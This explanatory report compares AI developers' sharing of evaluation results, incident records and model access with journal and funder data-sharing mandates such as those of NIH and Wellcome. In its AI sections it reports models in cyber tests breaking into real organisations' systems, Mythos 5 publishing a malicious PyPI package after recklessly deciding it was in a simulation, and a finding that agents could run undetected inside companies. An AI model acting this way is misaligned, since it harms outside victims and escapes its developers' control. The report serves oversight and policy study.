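# Can voluntary mandates get AI developers to share evaluation results, incident data and model access?

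## What would AI developers share, and how can compliance be measured?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They test each model before release, monitor how staff and customers use it, and keep records of both. They therefore hold most of the evidence about whether a model is dangerous, and outsiders who want to judge the risk have to ask them for it.

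A safety-relevant artifact is something an AI developer holds that an outsider needs to judge a model's risks. It may be an evaluation result, a record of an incident, or access to the model and the company's files. Journals, research funders and medical regulators have spent two decades trying to make scientists and drug companies share comparable material, and researchers have counted how often they shared it. Applying those counts to AI requires being clear about what a developer would share, how binding its promise was, and what counts as keeping it.

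### Evaluation results

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In cybersecurity, a tester might give the model software with a hidden flaw and see whether it can find the flaw and break in. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports five named cybersecurity evaluations (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym), along with tests on simulated networks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The company concludes that Opus 5 outperforms the earlier Opus 4.8 but falls short of Mythos 5, particularly at exploiting the flaws it finds.

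Outsiders can use a score to compare models, but for little else. To rerun the test, they need to know the prompts, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on. Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and did, show why it failed, which could be because it could not do the task, refused, ran out of time or hit a software bug. The score is the same in each case.

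Some results are judgements rather than scores. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting against the intentions of the people it works for) from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents had left the company less certain. Nobody can rerun that judgement the way they could rerun a test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. It is much easier to check whether a company published its risk judgement than whether the judgement was right.

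### Incident data

Incident data are records of cases in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised. A useful record covers what the system did, how people found out and what the developer changed afterwards. A good example is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. During hacking exercises, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for roughly an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

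The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic found these itself by searching 141,006 old evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations and promised wider monitoring and stricter checks on the outside firms that build its tests.

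That report would have satisfied any checklist, but its explanation was wrong. In July, Anthropic considered the episodes closer to an operational failure than to misalignment because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It retracted this in September, after its staff reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had reasoned its way towards a convenient belief. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to give wide access to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for catastrophic risks.

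The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already said outside investigators of a serious incident would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, among other things. Most of this goes well beyond a written report.

### Structured access

Structured access gives outsiders controlled use of a model or its internal records under agreed terms, without giving them copies. In the most limited form, an outsider types prompts through an interface and reads the answers, much as a customer would. Deeper access includes the model's raw reasoning, versions without safeguards, and the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Access can also extend to company records such as logs, source code and training details. *Expanding External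 Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this range into levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that in practice outsiders often get only the interface, and that developers decide how much access to give.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared much more for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI in-house. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not yet make such an operation hard to shut down. Anthropic went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (October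 2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. This makes the team an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer.

### Who the outsiders are

Academics mostly work with models that are already on the market. With methods and transcripts, they could rerun a published test, look for scoring errors and check whether the test measures what its name suggests. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR often get access before release and could compare a company's whole risk argument with the private evidence for it. A government institute could test abilities whose details should not be published. Commercial auditors are newer to this work; Anthropic lists the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators. Such auditors could check whether a company follows its own written procedures, which requires logs and interviews more than access to the model.

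Access to private evidence can change a reviewer's conclusions. Anthropic periodically writes a risk report arguing how dangerous its models are. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which would have been hard to argue from the public version alone.

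### Four strengths of obligation

Promises to share vary in how strongly they bind developers. The weakest form is a norm, an expectation that nobody has formally accepted and that carries no penalty beyond a worse reputation. When Anthropic published its July incidents, it encouraged other labs to search their own transcripts, and such searches might one day become a norm. Outsiders could see that a company had published no results, but they couldn't tell whether it never looked, found nothing, or found something and kept quiet.

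A voluntary mandate is a rule that its subjects agree to follow, stated as an obligation but with no legal penalty for breaking it. One example is the White House Accord, which six US companies signed in September 2026 and which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The public can see whether a signatory has named an evaluator, but only the evaluator knows whether it got what it needed, and it may have reasons not to complain. METR says that its work depends on good relations with the companies and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. Someone who does expose a breach can embarrass the company, but no one can fine it for breaking the pledge.

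A funder condition ties the duty to share to money or another resource that the funder can withhold. A foundation might hold back the last instalment of a grant until the researcher has put the data in a public archive. The funder can check compliance before it pays, and can penalise a breach without going to court. At OpenAI, by contrast, the developer is the party with something to withhold. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. It also reviews and approves what they publish.

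A legal duty is a requirement in statute or regulation that an authority can enforce, usually with fines. A regulator with the power to demand documents can find breaches that leave no public trace. Enforcement also depends on how precisely the duty is worded. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues object that it does not specify what "appropriate" means in practice. It would be hard to punish a company for falling short of such a vague standard. A company may well respond less to a fine that no one can impose than to a grant officer who reads every report.

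### Declared, actual and usable sharing

Declared sharing is a statement that material is or will be available. In a research paper, this is the data availability statement, which says where the data are or how to ask for them. Declarations are easy to count because a program can search for them. Actual sharing has been confirmed by someone who tried to get the material. Usable sharing is complete and documented enough for an outsider to check the original claim.

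An evaluator can have real access and still be unable to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several ways this happens: query limits low enough to undermine a test, model updates during a test that invalidate earlier results, and providers switching to a weaker model without notice when their servers are overloaded. Evaluators can also have too little time. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

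Any count of what developers share also has to record who received it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss, but the public mostly had to take its word for the findings. Anthropic redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but that review drew on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Counting redactions would rank the review as more open than the assessment, even though its reviewers saw less internal material.

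Measured compliance can vary widely depending on what counts as keeping a promise. In an invented example, 20 developers each make five promises to share particular material with outside researchers. A year later, the developers have publicly stated that the material is available for 90 of the 100 promises. Researchers request the material for all 100 and receive something in 40 cases, but only 5 of those packages are complete enough to check the developer's claim. The compliance rate could accurately be reported as 90% based on public statements, 40% based on whether researchers received anything, or 5% based on whether they could check the claim.

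The choice of denominator distorts the measured compliance rate just as much. Suppose the industry has 50 such developers, 30 of which promised nothing. Suppose also that half of the 100 promises were conditional, like a promise to release the record of any serious incident, and that their conditions never arose. The 40 promises that were delivered were then all among the 50 that came due, and 45 of those 50 had a public statement.

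| What counts as sharing | All 50 developers (250 possible promises) | The 20 signatories (100 promises) | Cases where sharing was due (50 promises) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 36% | 90% | 90% |
| Actual | 16% | 40% | 80% |
| Usable | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The same 40 deliveries give a rate of 80% or 16%, depending on the base. The right base for measuring whether signatories keep their promises is the cases that came due, since the middle column counts 50 promises that had not yet come due as failures. The base for measuring how much of the industry outsiders can see into has to be all developers. A pledge that attracts only companies that were already open can score very well on the first measure and barely change the second.

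With AI developers, outsiders also often cannot know how many incidents should have been reported. In July 2026 Anthropic knew of three break-ins. A fourth, from January, was later found in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that searches less carefully will have fewer incidents to report and will appear to have a better reporting record. Participation is also hard to measure. METR let companies drop out of its pilot without public notice, so readers of its report, which names four companies, cannot tell how many started.

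### Why compare AI developers with scientists?

AI developers and scientists seem to face similar incentives when deciding whether to share. A scientist who shares a data set spends time cleaning and documenting it, and may help a rival publish first or a critic find a mistake, while everyone else gets the benefit. A developer that opens its records also spends staff time and risks exposure, while the public benefits from greater safety. In both cases the holder knows far more than the person asking, who may not even know which file to ask for.

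Commercial secrecy could undermine the comparison with academia. Anthropic described its November redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and few academic data sets would be as valuable to a competitor. Drug companies may be a closer match because they also guard valuable secrets.

Some of the material is also dangerous to share. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can probe a model's safety filters learns how to bypass them. If that information leaked, it would help attackers. Medical researchers have to protect their patients' privacy, but a leaked patient file does not help anyone break into a computer network.

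The number of holders also matters. Thousands of laboratories produce research data, so compliance rates are fairly steady, and a researcher whom one laboratory turns away can sometimes use another's data. With six signatories, one company changing its mind moves the rate by 17 percentage points, and an evaluator whom that company turns away cannot get access to the same unreleased model elsewhere.

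## How often do researchers hand over data when a journal tells them to?

Scientists need journals to publish their work, which gives journals some power over what scientists share. Many journals now have a data policy. The mildest encourage authors to share their data, others require a data availability statement, and the strictest make authors put the data in an archive before the paper comes out. Researchers have tested all three kinds of policy, mostly by writing to authors or looking for the files online.

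Few authors who promise to share data on request do so. Sharing is far more common when a journal requires it for publication, but many authors still ignore the rule unless somebody checks.

### Asking authors for their data

In one of the largest tests, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 papers whose statements said the authors would share it. Only 123 authors (6.8%) supplied the data, according to *The data transparency crisis in research* (Martin-Rodriguez, Fernandez-Gonzalo and Moher, 2026). *Promised Data Unavailable?*, by Nuijten, puts the total number of replies at 254. Nearly half of the authors who replied therefore sent data, but more than 1,500 never answered. A requester can't tell whether an author who doesn't answer is unwilling, has changed address or never saw the email.

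*Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals* (Savage and Vickers, 2009) tested whether authors followed a binding rule. PLOS, an open-access publisher, published papers only if their authors agreed to share data on reasonable request. Savage asked ten authors for data and received one data set. Four refused outright. Vickers, who sat on the editorial board of a PLOS journal, then reminded those four of the rule, but none sent any data. One said he would have published elsewhere had he known about the rule. The sample is tiny, but a result this poor would be unlikely if even half of all authors complied.

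The *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, had a stricter data-sharing policy for clinical trials than for other research. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* (Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2016) examined 50 *BMJ* papers with statements that their data were available. The researchers obtained data from 5 of the 21 trials that the stricter policy covered, and from 2 of the 29 other papers, whose authors had promised data voluntarily.

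That is 24% of the trials against 7% of the rest, which looks like a benefit from the policy. But with so few papers, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 47% for the trials and from 1% to 23% for the rest. The sample also went back to 2009, and the *BMJ* only began requiring a commitment to share in 2013, so the policy may have bound some of the trials only loosely. The researchers did not pursue data that needed a formal application or ask the journal to step in. Doing either might have raised both rates.

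Half of the 16 authors who replied raised conditions that their published statements had left out, such as signing a contract, paying, or travelling to the authors' university. The policy covered any "reasonable request", and the *BMJ*'s editor had written that the journal was "not in a position to adjudicate" what was reasonable. That left the decision to the authors, and one of them judged this request unreasonable.

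Evolutionary biologists were more forthcoming. Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013), in *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, requested one common type of genetic data behind 57 recent papers and received 34 data sets, in about eight days on average. The files were simple tables, the papers were at most about two years old, and no patients were involved. Even so, the team had to send more than one email for about half the papers and annoyed some authors by mentioning the journal's policy.

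| Who asked | Why the authors should have shared | Papers | Data obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | Their own published statement | 1,792 | 123 (7%) |
| Savage and Vickers | PLOS rule | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, trials | *BMJ* policy and their own statement | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, other papers | Their own published statement | 29 | 2 (7%) |
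| Vines and colleagues | Policies of two biology journals | 57 | 34 (60%) |

### When the journal requires only a statement

In July 2018 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring a data sharing statement with every clinical trial. It did not require sharing, so an author could comply by writing that the data were unavailable.

In *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (2021), Danchev, Min and colleagues looked at 487 trials that three of the most prestigious medical journals published under the new rule. In 334 (69%), the authors declared that they would share their data. Only two data sets were freely available on a journal's website, and both came from the same trial. In another 89 papers, the authors promised data through a repository, an archive that stores data and manages access to them, but the researchers found the data for only 17.

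Many of the promises had not come due when Danchev's team checked in April 2020, so it would be unfair to call the other 72 broken. Nearly half of the authors who declared sharing had set an embargo, a period during which they kept the data to themselves, and some were waiting for regulators to approve the product. The count shows how little data a reader could get at the time of the check, up to 21 months after the rule began.

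In *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals*, Bergeat, Lombard and colleagues (2022) tried to get data from 65 trials published before the rule change and 65 published after it. They succeeded with two in each group (3.1%). These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction, and most of the journals had barely adopted the rule. Eight of the ten declared an affiliation with the editors' committee, but only one had a policy that met its requirement, and only 11 of the 65 later papers carried a data-sharing statement. The study is better evidence that organisations can endorse a standard without applying it, which is an obvious risk with AI pledges too.

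In five of those 11 statements, the authors offered data on request. Bergeat's team followed the instructions but never reached any of them. All four data sets the team did obtain came from authors who had published no statement.

PLOS went further in 2014 and required both the data and a statement. Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, classified 47,593 of the resulting statements. By early 2016, fewer than 1% of papers lacked one. But only about a fifth of the statements named a repository or similar source, as PLOS strongly recommended. Most said that everything was in the paper or its supplementary files, and 15,128 used the same sentence to say so. Federer's team did not check those files, but papers often contain only summaries, which are not enough to redo the analysis. Two papers still had placeholder text where the link or database name should have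 been, so presumably no editor had read their statements closely.

In an earlier study, Nuijten, who studies reproducibility in psychology, and colleagues checked whether articles that promised to share data had done so. Among the PLOS articles in their sample that made this promise, the data were missing for 134 (29%).

A meta-analysis of 105 studies of medical research, covering about 2.1 million papers, found the same gap on a larger scale. It estimated that 8% of papers published since 2016 declared their data public, but only 2% had verifiably public data. Declarations rose from about 4% of papers in 2014 to 9% in 2020, but actual sharing did not detectably increase.

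### Encouraging and requiring

Hamilton, Page and colleagues (2022), in *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available*, compared a random sample of 306 cancer papers from 2019 with the policies of the journals that published them. The odds of finding data at journals that only encouraged sharing were 1.1 times those at journals with no policy, which is no detectable difference. At journals that required all authors to share, the odds were 9.5 times as high.

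Odds are the number of papers that share data divided by the number that don't, and comparing odds can make a gap in sharing rates sound larger than it is. Of the 29 papers under a full mandate, 14 (48%) shared their data and the other 15 did not comply. The published odds ratio implies a rate of about 9% at journals with no policy, so papers under a mandate were roughly five times as likely to share. None of the six papers that also had to share their analysis code did so. When journals required a data availability statement, which takes much less work than sharing data, 45 of 51 papers included one.

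Authors said their data were public in 59 of the 306 papers, and Hamilton's team found the data for 49. Only one data set met all of the team's standards for reuse, which included a permanent identifier, a licence and a file format that doesn't require particular commercial software. Many of the others may have been good enough for checking a result, but few authors had made that easy.

Vines and colleagues found a much larger effect among 229 genetics papers. Journals that recommended archiving had data online for 10 of 89 papers, not significantly better than journals with no policy. Compared with journals with no policy, the odds of data being online were 17 times as high where archiving was a condition of publication, and 974 times as high where the journal also required a statement giving the data's location. The plausible range for the last figure runs from 98 to about 9,700, so the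 effect is large but its size is very uncertain. That figure also rests on just two journals, and Vines worked in the editorial office of one of them.

The two studies disagree about what the statement adds. In Hamilton's sample, requiring one made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for the rest of the journal's policy. A likely explanation is that a statement helps mainly when the journal also requires a data deposit, because the editor can then open the link and check that the data is there.

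Neither study randomly assigned authors to journals, so authors who were already willing to share may have chosen the strict ones. Federer and colleagues cite two surveys in which about a quarter of researchers said they would avoid journals with data-sharing policies. Prestige could matter too, since leading journals can demand more without losing authors. But Vines's team found that three of the strict journals had published 27 eligible papers in 2010, the year before the mandate, and none of their authors had archived any data. The journals were just as prestigious then, so prestige alone probably doesn't explain the sudden change, although some reluctant authors may have gone elsewhere once the rule took effect.

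An older survey of 50 high-impact journals points the same way. *Public Availability of Published Research Data in High-Impact Journals* (Alsheikh-Ali, Qureshi and colleagues, 2011) found that 59% of the papers under some data policy did not fully comply with it. But complete raw data were online for 47 of the papers under a policy and for none of the 149 papers that no policy covered.

Habits within a field may matter as much as the rules. *The rise of open data practices among bioscientists* (2025) reports that 91.5% of a sample of 2023 bioscience papers from the University of Edinburgh shared at least some data. In an international sample of papers on body clocks and mental health from the same year, only 8% did. Geneticists have had public archives for decades, and few of their data sets are as hard to release as psychiatric patients' records. A mandate that works in one field could fail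 in another, and AI developers have no comparable tradition of depositing test transcripts.

### Why deposit works better than a promise

Before publication, authors have the files to hand, remember what the columns mean and want the journal to publish their paper. *Supporting FAIR Practices In Scholarly Publishing with the Editorial Reference Handbook* (2026) notes that authors encounter a journal's policy when they are highly motivated to comply. A year later, their paper is out and they are busy with something else. One author in Vines's study had lost the data within a year of publishing, and two of the ten email addresses that Savage and Vickers tried no longer worked. *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age* (Vines, Albert and colleagues, 2013) showed that data become harder to get as papers age.

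A deposit rule also changes what happens when an author does nothing. When data are available on request, every interested reader has to write to the author, who can keep the data private by ignoring the email. Under a deposit rule, the author has to act only once, and the journal holds up the paper until they do.

Editors can also check a deposit when a paper is submitted, but they cannot know whether an author will answer a request for data years later. Ivimey-Cook, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2025), in *From policy to practice*, obtained submission records from two journals that tried this kind of check. In 2021, *Ecology Letters* let authors submit a paper with a promise to provide a link later. Of 201 submissions, 34 (17%) included a link, a count implied by the researchers' published test statistic. By late 2023, the journal required a link to data and code on submission and had an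 editor checking for it. Of 291 submissions, 124 (43%) then included one on the first attempt, before the editor had asked anyone for a missing link. Some of the rise may reflect a general trend towards openness, and the records do not show whether the files were complete.

*Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, a biology journal, sends papers back if the authors have not provided data. Of 2,000 research submissions with data behind them, 96.5% appeared to include a link to the data or an upload. The rate is high partly because the records exclude papers that editors sent back and authors did not resubmit, but enforcement should filter out such papers. Only about a third of the submissions seemed to include code, which the policy also required. The submission form asked about data but not code.

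A research platform can remove the author's decision about whether to share. OpenSAFELY, a British platform for analysing health records, keeps patients' records private but makes publishing the analysis code a standard part of using the system. According to *OpenSAFELY*, all 59 completed papers that used the platform shared their code, compared with fewer than 0.5% of medical papers generally.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to publishing a paper is releasing a new model. At that point the company has just run its tests, its staff still know what the files mean, and it wants to get the product out. If it only promises to answer outsiders' questions after release, most of those advantages are lost. Developers could instead deposit transcripts and test settings before release with a body that controls access to them, much as medical repositories do with patient data. But AI developers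 publish their own system cards, so no editor can hold back the model until the files arrive.

### Do badges help?

Some journals have tried rewarding authors for sharing data instead of requiring them to. In January 2014, *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge on papers whose authors had put their data in an open repository. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* (Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues, 2016) compared the journal with four others in psychology. Before the badges, 2.5% of papers in *Psychological Science* reported open data. Afterwards the average was 22.8%, and the share reached 39.4% in the first half of 2015. At the other journals, it stayed at around 2% to 3%.

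Papers with badges also had better data. All 46 papers with a data badge had data where the authors said, and 83% of those data sets looked complete. Among papers at the comparison journals that pointed to data on a website or in a repository, 41% had data there and 16% had complete data. Editors awarded a badge only after authors showed that they met the criteria, so the scheme included a check as well as a reward.

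The badge itself may not have caused the rise. *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* repeats a criticism that *Psychological Science* introduced four other changes in the same year. Researchers who liked open data may also have started sending their papers to *Psychological Science*.

*Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) reports a randomised trial. The researchers emailed authors whose papers were under review at a medical journal, told all of them about data sharing, and offered a randomly chosen half of them a badge for doing it. Authors shared data openly for two of the 57 papers in the badge group and two of the 54 in the other group.

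The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The team had wanted 171 papers in each group, and the result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the odds of sharing to a ninefold increase. But the trial would very probably have detected an increase as large as the one in psychology. Badges may encourage researchers who can share easily and were already somewhat inclined to. They do not seem to influence medical researchers much, and I expect they would matter even less to a company guarding commercial secrets.

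A badge also does not guarantee that a result can be reproduced. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes a check of 25 papers with badges from *Psychological Science*. The checkers could reproduce the numbers in nine without help and in six more after contacting the authors. They could not fully reproduce the other ten, mainly because the papers did not explain the analysis clearly enough.

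### Why researchers refuse

Many researchers who withhold data don't explain why. In the three journals that Danchev and colleagues studied, authors said data were unavailable for 153 trials and gave no reason for 83 of them. They cited privacy for 15, ownership of the data for 14, and time or cost for only two. Researchers were franker in private, where two of the four who refused Savage and Vickers's requests cited the work involved and a third said he was not allowed to pass the data on.

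The best reason for withholding data is lack of consent. Five of the 11 authors who explicitly turned down Bergeat and colleagues said they lacked ethics approval to share. If patients never agreed to let outsiders use their records, an author is right to withhold them but should say so in the paper. Researchers planning a new study can ask for consent at the start. Where full release is impossible, a secure archive may let others check the work. Nuijten suggests that, if necessary, an outsider could visit the authors' institution and rerun the analysis on a computer with no internet connection.

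A temporary embargo is also fair if the authors announce it and it ends. Collecting data can take years, and they may reasonably want to write their next paper before sharing the data with competitors. Needing more time is a less convincing reason when authors first give it in reply to a request.

Preparing data for sharing takes effort, and about a quarter of respondents in *Complementary, alternative, and integrative medicine researchers' practices and perceived barriers* said they did not know how to do it. This is a good argument for training and paid support, but it does not excuse an author who accepted a journal's terms and then found them inconvenient. Other authors may be honest but have nothing to send because their files were lost. Collecting files earlier would address this.

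The most common worries in the same survey were that others would use the data in unintended ways (37%) or misinterpret them (32%). These are weak reasons to withhold data. Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues cite a review of 37 published reanalyses of clinical trials, 13 of which reached a different interpretation from the original paper. That is why outsiders need the data, though it might well alarm an author. Savage and Vickers suggest offering the original authors a right of reply, which seems a better way to deal with bad criticism than withholding the data to prevent it.

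AI developers can use only some of these excuses. Medical researchers' strongest reason for withholding data is to protect patients' privacy. Most AI evaluation results contain no patient records, so this reason rarely applies to them, but privacy can be a reason to withhold incident records, which may include users' private conversations. Lack of time is a poor excuse for a large company that has already written up the test for its system card.

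### Enforcement in 2026

Even a specific promise to share data can go unenforced, as Nuijten found when her group tried to check a surprising trial of mindfulness therapy in *JAMA Psychiatry*. The authors had said that they would upload the data when the journal accepted the paper, and that anyone could use them for any purpose after a 12-month embargo. The embargo had passed, but the group emailed the authors for nine months and got no reply. When the group complained, the journal answered that it encouraged sharing but did not require it, and that it could not make the authors approve the request.

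That was true of the data, but it didn't address the data availability statement, which the journal required and which had turned out to be false. As Nuijten says, the editors could have corrected the statement to read that the data were not available, or attached a note of concern to the paper. Neither step needs the authors' cooperation.

Martin-Rodriguez and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that compliance with data policies remained low, enforcement weak and monitoring almost non-existent. They want journals to reject papers submitted without data before review, unless the researchers have a legitimate reason and arrange controlled access. Moher, one of the three co-authors, said in Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'weak' enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) that journals should stop accepting offers to share data on request. He also said they should check that the data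 can be accessed before they accept a paper.

Only a minority of journals have strict rules, even in a field where such rules have worked. Of the 275 ecology and evolution journals that Ivimey-Cook and colleagues reviewed, 38% required authors to share data, and at most 23% required it in time for peer review. The *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine* recently began requiring authors to share both data and code. Martin-Rodriguez doubts that journals acting alone will be enough and thinks the large publishing groups will have to commit. Until they do, an author who dislikes one journal's rule can submit the paper to another.

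## Does compliance rise when a funder can withhold money?

Most scientists would find it harder to replace a grant than to switch journals. Many funders also pay in instalments, so they can stop paying partway through a project. The best-documented case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. In 2005 NIH asked the scientists it funds to put their papers in PubMed Central, its free online archive. It made this a requirement in 2008, and in 2013 it began delaying the grants of scientists who had not complied.

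Compliance rose each time. It rose most when NIH introduced the requirement, even though the agency was punishing hardly anyone, and by several more percentage points when payments were threatened. But these results are for papers, which authors can deposit in minutes. There is less evidence on research data, and it is less encouraging.

### The voluntary request

NIH began asking authors for their papers in May 2005 and let them delay public release by up to 12 months. By the end of that year it should have received 43,000 papers, according to Open Access News' *NIH report to Congress* (2006). It received 1,636, or 3.8%.

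However, an official notice (NIH, 2009) put the figure for the voluntary stage at 19%. That count runs to December 2007 and covers papers "from all sources", including those that publishers submitted for their authors. The 3.8% covers only the first eight months and seems to leave out most of what publishers supplied. Zerhouni (2008), then NIH's director, told Congress in *The Public Access Policy of the National Institutes of Health* that 14,397 of 189,000 papers (7.6%) had become public by the end of 2007. That count would have excluded papers still in their 12-month delay. The total was also uncertain, since the three sources put NIH's output at roughly 65,000, 80,000 and 71,000 papers a year.

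The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Albanese (2008), in *Is the NIH Mandate Working?*, compared the 4% with a projected 55–60% under the requirement, a roughly fourteenfold increase, and called it a "stunning turnaround". Measured from 19%, compliance roughly tripled, which is still a large effect.

Early on, copyright was a more serious obstacle to depositing papers than lack of awareness or the effort involved. NIH told Congress that lack of awareness was not the main problem, and NNLM, a network of medical libraries, reported that 84% of the scientists who deposited a paper needed ten minutes or less. In the NIH Public Access Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2006), a member from MIT reported that scientists there often lacked the final peer-reviewed version of their paper, and had no agreement with the publisher that would let them deposit it. Most of the group, which included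 publishers and librarians, wanted NIH to make deposit compulsory.

### The requirement

In December 2007, Congress told NIH to require the scientists it funded to deposit their papers in an archive. The new rule applied to papers that journals accepted from 7 April 2008. The law bound NIH, which made deposit a condition of every grant, so for the scientists it was a funder's requirement. From late May, they also had to give a paper's archive number, or proof of submission, whenever they cited it in an application or progress report.

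NIH estimated that it received 56% of papers in the first five months. Richard Poynder, a journalist who questioned the agency in 2012, puts the rate at 49% by the end of 2008 and 70% by the end of 2009. By March 2012 it was 75%, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Interagency Public Access Coordination* (2012).

In Albanese's monthly figures, submissions reached a record 1,255 in January 2008, after the law passed but before it applied to anyone, so publicity or anticipation must have played some part in the rise. They then jumped from 1,852 in March to 2,765 in April, when the requirement began. NIH improved its submission system in June and released another tool in August, too late to explain that jump.

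NIH was doing little to punish offenders at this point. It told Poynder that its institutes sent letters to scientists who had not complied, but that it kept no statistics on enforcement. *NIH To Enforce OA Policy* (Grant, 2012) describes the rule as "only loosely enforced, if at all". A voluntary pledge might still have worked less well, because NIH could refuse future grants to anyone who broke the rule, and scientists had to supply archive numbers to the same agency that would decide on those grants.

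Publishers also handled much of the depositing. Several hundred publishers deposited final articles for their authors, and thousands of journals sent in manuscripts. In a comment on Poynder's article, Alicia Wise of the publisher Elsevier estimated that more than 60% of the manuscripts in the archive came from journals whose publishers handled deposit. A scientist could comply with NIH's rule just by choosing a journal that did this.

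### Stopping the payment

In November 2012 NIH announced that it would delay continuation awards, the yearly instalments of grants it had already approved, if papers from the grant were missing from the archive. The delays applied to awards starting from 1 July 2013. NIH's *Upcoming Changes to Public Access Policy Reporting Requirements* (2012) sets out how the check works:

1. Each paper in the archive has a unique number, and grantees must give it when they report the paper.
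2. Once a year, the scientist who leads the project files a progress report online. The form draws the scientist's publications from an NIH account that also tracks whether each one complies.
3. If the report includes a paper that does not comply, the system automatically emails the grantee and asks for a reply two weeks before the next budget year starts.
4. NIH holds back the next instalment until the grantee proves that the paper complies or gives a satisfactory explanation, such as the death of its only author.

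Software does the checking, so NIH can cover every grant at little cost. NIH also contacts a named person who wants the money and can usually fix the problem. Researchers who ignored Gabelica's emails about their data lost nothing, whereas a scientist who ignores NIH's email has to wait for the next instalment. The penalty ends once the scientist complies, which makes it practical for small lapses. Cancelling a whole grant over one missing paper would be so harsh that the agency would probably never do it.

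A scientist could try to avoid the check by leaving a paper off the report. NIH requires grantees to list every paper and certify that the list is complete. Scientists also have their own reasons to list papers, because they want credit for them and papers show that a project has been productive. The check is weaker once a grant ends, because NIH has no further instalment to delay. It can then catch a missing paper only if the scientist applies for more money.

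Authors responded before NIH had delayed any awards. *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts* (Price, 2013) reports that they approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive in May 2013, up from an average of 5,100 a month in 2011–12. At 80,000 papers a year, NIH-funded scientists would publish about 6,700 a month, so many authors were probably clearing a backlog. By April 2014 compliance had reached 82%, according to *Funding agencies punish researchers who don't comply with open-access policy* (Physics Today, 2014).

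### The Wellcome Trust

The Wellcome Trust, a large British medical charity, had required open access since 2006 and would pay the journals' fees, but compliance was 55% in March 2012. That June it announced that it would punish non-compliance by withholding the last payment of a grant, typically 10% of the total, according to Bio-IT World's *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012). Chemistry World's *UK charitable foundation will cut the grants of scientists* reports that it would also ignore papers that were not open access when judging a scientist's record, and refuse new grants to anyone in breach. These last two penalties affect even scientists whose grants have ended.

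Wellcome withheld 63 payments in the year to April 2014, and compliance rose to 69%.

| Funder and period | Rule | What the funder counted | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
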